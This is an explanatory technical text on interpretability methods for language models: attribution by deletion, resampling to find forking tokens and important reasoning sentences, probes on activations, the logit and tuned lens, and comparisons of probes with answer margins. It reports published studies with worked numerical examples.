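Deleting both copies of the opening days lowers the probability of YES from 0.88 to 0.50, which shows that the copies together raised it, for that model, prompt and method of deletion. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.19, but the equal values don't show that the model used both copies equally. One model might take "Tuesday" from the first copy and use the second only when the first is missing, while another might combine the two. Both models could give the same probabilities for all four versions of the prompt, and the Shapley values would then be the same too.

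Changing "Tuesday" to "Monday" in only one copy might show which copy has more influence when they conflict, but it wouldn't show the model's internal steps. Shilpika and colleagues state this limit and make no claims about the model's decision process.

Inferring a mechanism from the effects of inputs can go wrong even with a formal rule. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends leave-one-out to label each passage as either support from the prompt or something the model mainly knew from training. A passage gets the second label if its share of the positive scores is below an equal share. In the museum prompt with two copies, both score 0, so the rule would attribute the opening days to the model's own knowledge. But without the copies, the model gives YES a probability of only 0.50, so deleting both together would reveal the mistake.

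## Resampling a response to find where the answer was settled

Suppose a model reasons in writing about the museum before it answers, and YES has a probability of 0.99 at the answer token. A researcher deletes everything after the first sentence of the reasoning and has the model generate the rest again 100 times. Of the new responses, 55 end in YES. The answer was therefore still close to even after the first sentence and became nearly certain later. Neither the final probability nor a deletion experiment on the prompt shows where that happened.

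To find where the answer was settled, a researcher can restart the model from successive points in its response and count how often each answer follows. Restarting requires only the text, because the model can recompute from it everything it carried from one step to the next.

### Forking Paths Analysis

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed this into a search for forking tokens, which change the distribution of final answers when replaced by a likely alternative. They start with one response, the base path, generated by always taking the model's most likely token. At each position, they take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generate 30 continuations from each. A second model then extracts the final answer from every continuation.

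This gives an outcome distribution at each position, which is the probability of each final answer given the text so far. Let $x^*_{<t}$ be the base path before position $t$, and let $R$ be a vector with a 1 for the answer that a continuation reaches and a 0 for every other answer. With $S$ continuations from each candidate token $w$,

$$o_{t,w} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R\left(x^{(s)}_{t,w}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x^*_{<t})\; o_{t,w}.$$

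For example, the second sentence about the museum might begin "The museum closes on", with three likely next tokens:

| Next token | Probability | Share of continuations ending in YES | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Monday | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| one | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.55. If the base path continues with "Tuesday", the probability of YES jumps to 0.98 in a single step.

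Bigelow and colleagues' published formula also weights each continuation by its probability. If the continuations are random draws, the likely ones already appear more often, so the weighting would count their probability twice. The plain average above avoids this.

To find jumps automatically, they measure how far each outcome distribution is from the one at the start, then fit straight lines to the series of distances, with abrupt breaks between the lines. They count a response as having a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as no breaks.

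A token with a probability of $p$ can't change the probability of any answer by more than $1-p$, because the distribution before the token is the probability-weighted average of the distributions after each possible token. "Tuesday" could move YES by up to 0.5, but a token with a probability of 0.95 could move it by at most 0.05. Yet Bigelow and colleagues found that many of their strongest change points fell on tokens with high probabilities. Some of these change points must mark small jumps, be a few tokens away from the actual jump, or result from sampling noise. The test produced false alarms when the outcome distribution barely moved, and the researchers adjusted its noise settings by hand to reduce them.

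### Forks in GPT-3.5

The experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Each response took about a million tokens to analyse. The results were:

| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
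| AQuA | Answer multiple-choice maths questions | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Some change points mark only where the model writes its answer, not a hidden turning point. In LastLetter, the outcome distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer and then concentrated on it, as expected of any model that hadn't decided earlier. Many change points in AQuA and MMLU also came near the end of the response.

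The survival column estimates the chance that a randomly sampled run would get through the whole base path without drawing a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. If $h_t$ is the probability of drawing such a token at position $t$, the usual formula for survival is the product of $1-h_t$ over all positions. Even a 2 per cent risk at each of 60 tokens reduces survival to 0.30.

The CoinFlip figures are hard to reconcile. For nearly all of these questions, GPT-3.5's answer distribution was concentrated on one answer from the first token. If the model had really had an 80 per cent chance of switching to another answer, that answer would also have appeared in the distribution at the start. The discrepancy may be due to noise, because when 30 continuations are weighted by their probabilities, one or two can dominate the result, and tokens that make no difference may then appear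 to change it.

One example is a HotpotQA question whose correct answer is the actress Robin Tunney. She was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where GPT-3.5 had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972 and wrote "Mia". Mia Sara was born on 19 June 1967. From that token on, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the final answer, whereas continuations from "Robin" had completely different outcomes. GPT-3.5 later also falsely claimed that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, but by then the answer no longer depended on that claim.

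Bigelow and colleagues compared three simpler measures of confidence on this question. When they generated 300 full responses from the start, the most common answer was Robin Tunney. At the end of the base path, however, the answer token for Mia Sara had a probability close to 100 per cent, and GPT-3.5 reported about the same confidence when asked for a percentage. These last two measures would be misleading about how stable the model's answer was. Analysing the model's internals at the final token would be no better, because the token that needs explaining is the earlier "Mia".

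Other forks were at less obvious tokens. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket, although the bracket only introduced a unit that the solution didn't need. The correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start but had disappeared from the outcome distribution before the end.

The percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to current models, whose long reasoning differs from the short step-by-step solutions of GPT-3.5, an older model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports forks in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and gives three examples from GSM8k. In one, Llama's most likely token after "There are 4 friends" was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. Weakening a direction in the activations that favours common tokens moved "invited" from second or third place to first, and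 the new solution counted the host.

This connects an internal cause to a particular fork, but the paper calls the examples illustrative and doesn't isolate the token's effect. The new solutions come from the modified model, so the changed activations may also have helped after the fork. A researcher could test this by forcing the unmodified model to write "invited" and letting it continue.

### Resampling compared with attention

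Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling and internal analysis to the same reasoning texts, using sentences rather than tokens as units. Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

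For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. A new sentence that means the same as the old one gives no information about what the old one contributed. They therefore kept only replacements that differed enough in meaning, according to a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. If $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the final answer after a replacement, the importance of the sentence is

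$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

An older method interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. These forced answers changed most after calculations, while resampling gave the most importance to plans and to sentences in which the model expressed doubt or backtracked. Both results can be right, because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that moment, but once the model has written the plan, it will probably do the calculation anyway.

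One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model first settled on 20. In sentence 13 (counting from zero), it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forced answers didn't show this change because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

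For the internal analysis, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights to measure how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four later. Some heads concentrated their attention on a few sentences, and the researchers called these receiver heads. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although the correlation was also fairly high among randomly chosen heads, at 0.45.

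Since attention weights alone don't establish an effect, they also used an intervention. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the next-token distributions changed in each later sentence. To compare this with resampling, they calculated how much keeping a sentence, instead of replacing it, raised or lowered the chance that a later sentence with a given meaning would appear. The average rank correlations across the 20 responses were:

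| Methods compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Bogdan and colleagues call the agreement between blocked attention and resampling substantial, given that the two measure partly different effects and that resampling is noisy. The agreement is consistent across responses, with positive correlations in 18 of the 20 in the first comparison and 19 in the second. But a correlation of about 0.2 is too low to use one method in place of the other for a particular sentence. Some of the disagreement is expected, because resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through other sentences, while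 blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct effect. A plan might have a large total effect on the conclusion but almost no direct effect, because the model takes the result from the calculation that followed the plan.

The table also compares effects on later sentences, which may not be effects on the final answer. For example, self-checking sentences were among the three kinds that receiver heads attended to most, but they had little importance for the answer when measured by resampling. Someone who used receiver heads to find turning points would pick out many checks that confirmed an answer the model was going to give anyway.

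Ablations give modest evidence that receiver heads, as a group, matter more than other heads. The model normally solved 64 per cent of a set of 32 problems. It solved 28 per cent after Bogdan and colleagues removed 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of all its heads, and 37 per cent after they removed 512 other heads from the same layers. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. These results don't show that attention to any particular sentence affected the answer.

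A sentence's position in the response also affects its score. Later sentences share attention with more earlier ones, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction for it was to ignore the nearest sentences. They also warn that blocking attention gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes every replacement itself. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plans and expressions of doubt were again the most important sentences by resampling and received more attention than calculations, but the researchers didn't repeat the blocking experiment.

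### Reading the outcomes from activations

If a model's activations contained the outcome distribution, a researcher could read it from them instead of generating a million tokens. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using Forking Paths Analysis to measure the outcomes. They presented the work as a workshop poster, and it covers only a handful of questions.

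They trained a probe, a small classifier, on Llama's activation at each token of ten responses to predict the outcome distribution at that token. As a control, they gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained a probe on its activations to predict Llama's outcomes. The prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

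Predictions from Gemma's activations improved on the simple guess by about nine-tenths as much as predictions from Llama's, so most of the information was available to another model that read the same text. The remaining difference suggests that Llama's activations contain something about its own future answers that isn't obvious from the words. It could also mean that Gemma, the smaller model, represents the text less well. Zur and colleagues tested the probes on tokens they had left out of training, but neighbouring tokens in a response usually have similar outcome distributions, so both errors might be larger on new questions.

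Prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information, so they also tried to control the outcome. In one question, a book sold for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and Llama had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3 per cent profit. Llama started its next step with "Now, we can calculate the loss", and the word "loss" shifted the outcome distribution from a 3 per cent profit to a 3 per cent loss.

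Zur and colleagues took the average activation from 500 responses that ended in the desired answer and subtracted the average from 500 that ended in a different one. They added this difference to Llama's activations from each token of the original response onwards, generating ten continuations each time. They then measured how much more often the desired answer followed than it would have without the change. The intervention worked fairly well before the word "loss" and almost never after it.

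Across the tokens of this response, success in steering the model towards the right answer correlated with that answer's original probability (0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale). The researchers interpret this as evidence that models are easiest to steer when they are uncertain. The example is consistent with that, but the correlation doesn't measure uncertainty directly, because a high probability for one answer can also mean that the model is nearly certain of it. A more cautious interpretation is that steering could strengthen an outcome that was still possible but couldn't easily bring back one that the text had ruled out.

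Some outcomes may be nearly certain before the model writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), before a model had written any reasoning, probes predicted whether it would call an external tool, with an accuracy above 90 per cent in all four combinations of model and test. The activations at that point are the same in every run on a given prompt, so a probe makes the same prediction each time. If the decisions came from random sampling, the probes could be this accurate only when most prompts had one very likely outcome from the start. Resampling would then find few forks.

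### Keeping the random draw fixed

Resampling with new random draws shows how often the model would reach an answer if it wrote the text again. One may instead want to know whether this particular response would have ended differently if something had been changed but the random draws had stayed the same. In Judea Pearl's causal theory, the first question is about an intervention and the second is about a counterfactual. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, answer the second by separating the model's computation from the random draws.

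Their method uses a known way of sampling from the softmax function. For each token, the software draws a random number $u_i$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logit $z_i$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + u_i).$$

Over many draws, each token is chosen at the rate given by its softmax probability. Suppose YES and NO have logits of 3 and 1 and draws of 0.2 and 1.5. Adding each draw to its logit gives totals of 3.2 and 2.5, so the model answers YES. Deleting the sentence about opening days lowers the gap between the logits from 2 to 0.2, with logits of, say, 2.1 and 1.9. With the same draws, the totals are 2.3 and 3.4, so the model would have answered NO.

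Usually nobody has recorded the draws, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample values consistent with the text the model wrote and reuse them after the change. In the museum example, a response that was originally YES stays YES with probability $0.55/0.88$, or about 62 per cent. A response that was originally NO always stays NO, because the deletion only makes YES less likely. Fresh resampling ignores the original answer and gives YES 55 per cent of the time in both cases.

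The counterfactual answer depends on how the software samples, which can't be inferred from the probabilities. Suppose that answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that a change to the prompt makes them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and that the model originally answered B. If the Gumbel draws are kept fixed, the answer stays B in 77 per cent of cases. Another correct method draws one number between 0 and 1 and assigns A, B and C successive parts of that range. B originally covers 0.5 to 0.8, but after the change C covers everything above 0.5, so B always changes to C. Both methods produce the right frequencies for both prompts, so measuring frequencies can't distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gumbel method on the grounds that it has long been used in models of human choice. Someone who runs the model doesn't have to assume a method, because they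 can check the sampling code and save the draws.

Fixed random draws are most useful for measuring side effects, because a change that has no effect leaves the text identical. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. Of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, 55 per cent now mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. The edit also changed other details, such as the museum's founding, which in one sentence went from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Even continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other.

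Some of those differences are only indirect effects of the edit, since one changed token alters the context for every later one. The method also ties each draw to a position in the text, so after an added word, the rest of the response no longer lines up with its original draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, uses the recovered draws to adjust how closely the new text follows the original.

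### Samples, alternatives and later corrections

Small samples can make forks appear where there are none. For an answer with a true probability of one half, the standard error of the observed share is about 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 5 points with 100. With 30 continuations, a rise from 55 to 65 per cent at one token could easily be sampling noise. Bigelow and colleagues found almost the same number of change points with 10 to 20 continuations as with 30, probably because their test combines evidence from neighbouring tokens. Keeping only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence reduces the sample further, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their importance scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

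The alternatives also have to be ones the model would plausibly write. Forcing a bizarre word into the reasoning might change the answer without showing much about how the original response could have gone. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), which edits sentences by hand, includes a neutral sentence as a control for the effect of unnatural text. But a strict probability threshold can exclude rare tokens that matter. If each token of a 4,000-token response has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a rare one that changes the answer, the chance of at least one such token is 98 per cent, and an analysis limited to alternatives with a probability above 5 per cent would miss them all.

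A sentence can also have no measured effect on the answer because the model corrects the change later. Suppose the second sentence of the reasoning wrongly says that the museum closes on Mondays, but the model always rereads the prompt and fixes the mistake before answering. Continuations with and without the error would all end in YES, and the sentence would score zero. That score faithfully measures the sentence's total effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence, because the error may have caused the rereading.

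*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) examines whether the model ignored a reasoning step. The experiment puts an error into the step and looks for cases in which the model still answers correctly. It then changes the activations at that step to see whether this makes the model follow the error. If the answer becomes wrong, the step could have misled the model, even though the model didn't follow it in the original run. Comparing the sentences that come after the error with those that come after its replacement can show whether the model was correcting a mistake or had never used the step.

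## Probes and answer probabilities read from the same model

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can identify the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Some researchers conclude that the activations of such a model contain information missing from its output. To test this, they have to compare the probe with the output probabilities on the same prompts, because the probabilities may also indicate the right answer, in which case finding it doesn't require the activations.

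### Training a probe

The most common probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activation $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer at one token position and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}},$$

where training sets the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. For a probe of correctness, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, runs the model on both texts and stores the activation at the last token. It trains a separate probe for every layer and keeps the layer that does best on a development set. The test then has to use questions that the probe has not seen.

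Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC doesn't show that the scores fall on the correct side of a given threshold.

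### What a successful probe leaves open

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave three vision-language models pictures of three to ten simple objects and yes/no questions about them, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. They trained probes to estimate how many other objects were in the picture, which the question had not asked about. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer was off by 0.60 objects on average, compared with 2.00 for a baseline that did not use the model. A probe given only the two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", was off by 1.78.

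The activations therefore contained a good estimate of the number of objects, but hardly any of that information reached the two logits that determined the answer. A successful probe shows that information is available in the model, but not that the model used it.

Information that a probe can read from the output may also have had no effect on the answer. When the researchers gave the probe roughly the 500 highest logits, its error fell to 0.84. The scores of those unlikely tokens varied with the number of objects, but this is not evidence that the number affected the choice between "yes" and "no".

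### Controls for probes

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. Their probes had to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

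| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost anything. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

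Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is a reasonable conclusion about encoding, but the control has to match the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an activation from written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching recovers it more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper's control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this control, with an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

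A different control replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this to Llama-3.1-8B and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained ones, so the probes detected something the model had learned, though not necessarily truth. A model might represent how often two words occur together, which would separate most true statements from most false ones.

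Negated statements help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects familiar word pairs, because "Paris is not in France" contains a familiar pair but is false. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the study counted any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, and that is a low bar.

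A probe may also classify an answer as true or false without using the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false answers by 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they blocked attention to the key words of the question, the probe's prediction flipped for some answers and hardly changed for others. They then ran the model on its answer alone, and the predictions that had hardly changed under blocking mostly stayed the same. Such predictions may still be correct, but they can't come from comparing the answer with the question. These cases tended to involve obscure facts, which the models got wrong more often.

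### Labels, and whether the model uses the direction

The labels used to train probes are a further problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned anything about Bissau. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict what the researchers know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Such probes also transferred poorly to new subjects, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

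Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models used the directions the probes had found. They pushed the activation at the end of "The city of Riga is in" along a probe's direction, then in the opposite direction, and measured the log probabilities of "Latvia" and of random tokens of the same length after each push. Suppose the log probability of "Latvia" rises by 0.5 with one push and falls by 0.5 with the other, while that of the random tokens rises and falls by 0.4. The difference between the two pushes is 1.0 for "Latvia" and 0.8 for the random tokens, so only 0.2 is specific to the right answer.

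They divided the specific effects by the unexplained variation in each experiment. The resulting averages were 0.155 for a simple probe based on the difference between class averages, 0.411 for a probe called TTPD, and 0.439 for their own probe, which has a third category for statements that are neither true nor false. TTPD's average was close to that of their probe, even though TTPD classified statements less accurately and transferred worse. A direction that affects the output can therefore still be unreliable for identifying true statements in new material.

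### The logit lens

A probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, needs no labels because it uses the columns of numbers that the model already has for scoring tokens. It applies them to the running vector $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ after a middle layer $\ell$, as if no layers remained:

$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right).$$

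Here $W$ contains the score vectors of all tokens, and norm is the model's final rescaling. Repeating this calculation after every layer gives a series of distributions that ends with the model's actual output distribution.

For the museum question, the lens might favour NO after layer 10 and YES after layer 20. The lens only shows what the model would output if the later layers added nothing, but those layers always run, so this shift would not mean that the model had first computed the answer NO and then replaced it with YES. Middle layers may also represent information in a form that later layers convert before it can be scored. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift, and reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

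The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a conversion for each layer, $\mathbf{h}_\ell \mapsto A_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{c}_\ell$, that makes the lens's distribution match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This improves predictions of the output from the middle layers. But because the conversion is trained only to predict the output, it may use information that is merely correlated with the eventual answer.

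The two answer scores across all layers contain more information than the final scores alone. In the experiment with pictures, a probe given the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer estimated the number of other objects with an error of 1.13, compared with 1.78 for a probe given only the two final logits. Much of this advantage came from having more inputs, since an equal number of final logits gave an error of 1.27.

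### How a probe and the answer can come apart

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's real output, and we can work out exactly what the margin can miss. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the final vector after rescaling. As in contrastive attribution, the margin is $m = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the column for YES minus the column for NO.

Now add a change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that is at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, so that $\mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0$. Then

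$$\mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

The margin stays the same, but the probe's score changes unless $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is also at right angles to the probe's direction $\mathbf{w}$.

For example, let $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 0$ and $\mathbf{h} = (2, 0)$. The margin of YES over NO is 2 and the probe's score is 1.2, so the probe gives "open" a probability of 0.77. Changing $\mathbf{h}$ to $(2, -3)$ leaves the margin at 2 but lowers the probe's score to $1.2 - 2.4 = -1.2$ and its probability of "open" to 0.23.

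This result covers only the choice between YES and NO, since the same change could raise the logit of another token. It also applies only to the vector after rescaling. A change made just before rescaling can lengthen the vector, and the rescaling then shrinks the margin.

This argument doesn't hold at earlier layers. A change at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ after layer 10 doesn't directly affect the margin, but a later MLP might respond to it by adding something along $\mathbf{u}$, and attention might carry it to later tokens. So the model can use the information even when the angle between the probe's direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is large, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

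### Ranking answers from the inside and the outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure whether a model has knowledge that its outputs don't express. They pair every right answer to a question with every wrong one, and define knowledge, $K$, as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score computed from its output probabilities.

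The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, and another language model judged which were right. If a model never wrote the correct answer, the researchers added it from a database. They tested three output scores, which were the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). To get P(True), they showed the model its question with an answer, asked whether the answer was correct and read the probability of the token "True".

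One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma, the scores were:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
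| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But its scores are all below 0.5, so a 0.5 cutoff for accepting individual answers would reject every one. A model's output probabilities can also rank answers perfectly and still fail at a fixed cutoff.

The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best output score averaged 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama (a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14 per cent). P(True) was the best output score in every combination, and it did especially well for Llama. Asking Llama to check its answers reveals much of what seems hidden when one considers only the answers themselves.

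In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every wrong one, although the model had not written a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The database's answer came from a different source than the wrong ones, so its wording might have helped the probe. It seems unlikely that the probe was just favouring typical answers. The right answers in the training data were mostly the model's top choices, so a probe that had learned this preference would have given a lower score to an answer the model never wrote.

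The practical gain was small. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 was correct 23.7 per cent of the time, against 22.3 per cent for choosing the most probable answer. The definition also requires a comparison with every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested three. A better output score could narrow the gap, and a better probe could widen it.

### A model that always says YES

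Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used a much simpler task that can show where the information gets lost. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change, such as an added "not", that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right in half the cases.

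Villuri and colleagues tested a layer-18 linear probe on logical structures that they had left out of its training. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. On the same prompts, the margin between YES and NO, which needed no training, had an AUC of 0.887. The model's output probabilities therefore contained most of what the probe found.

The margin of YES over NO was always positive, so the model always answered YES and its answers contained no information about validity. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the model switches to NO. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one 2.4, the probabilities of YES are 0.97 and 0.92, counting only the YES and NO tokens. Someone who saw only the 0.92 would think the model was confident that the conclusion was valid, but that probability is low for this model and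 prompt.

Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold from zero to about 2.93, which they again fitted on other logical structures. In the example, 3.5 now counts as YES and 2.4 as NO. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin close to zero and raising accuracy to 82 per cent. The ranking of the conclusions stayed similar (correlation 0.79).

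The threshold depends on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt was rephrased, accuracy was 77 to 83 per cent if the average margin stayed similar, but 63 to 75 per cent if it shifted by two standard deviations. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93).

Larger models needed less help:

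| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The drop in the 8B model's written answers occurred because the model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, not because of its threshold. Reading the margin avoids this problem, which is similar to but milder than the mismatch between first tokens and full answers.

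### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose a model whose answers carry no information. They distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

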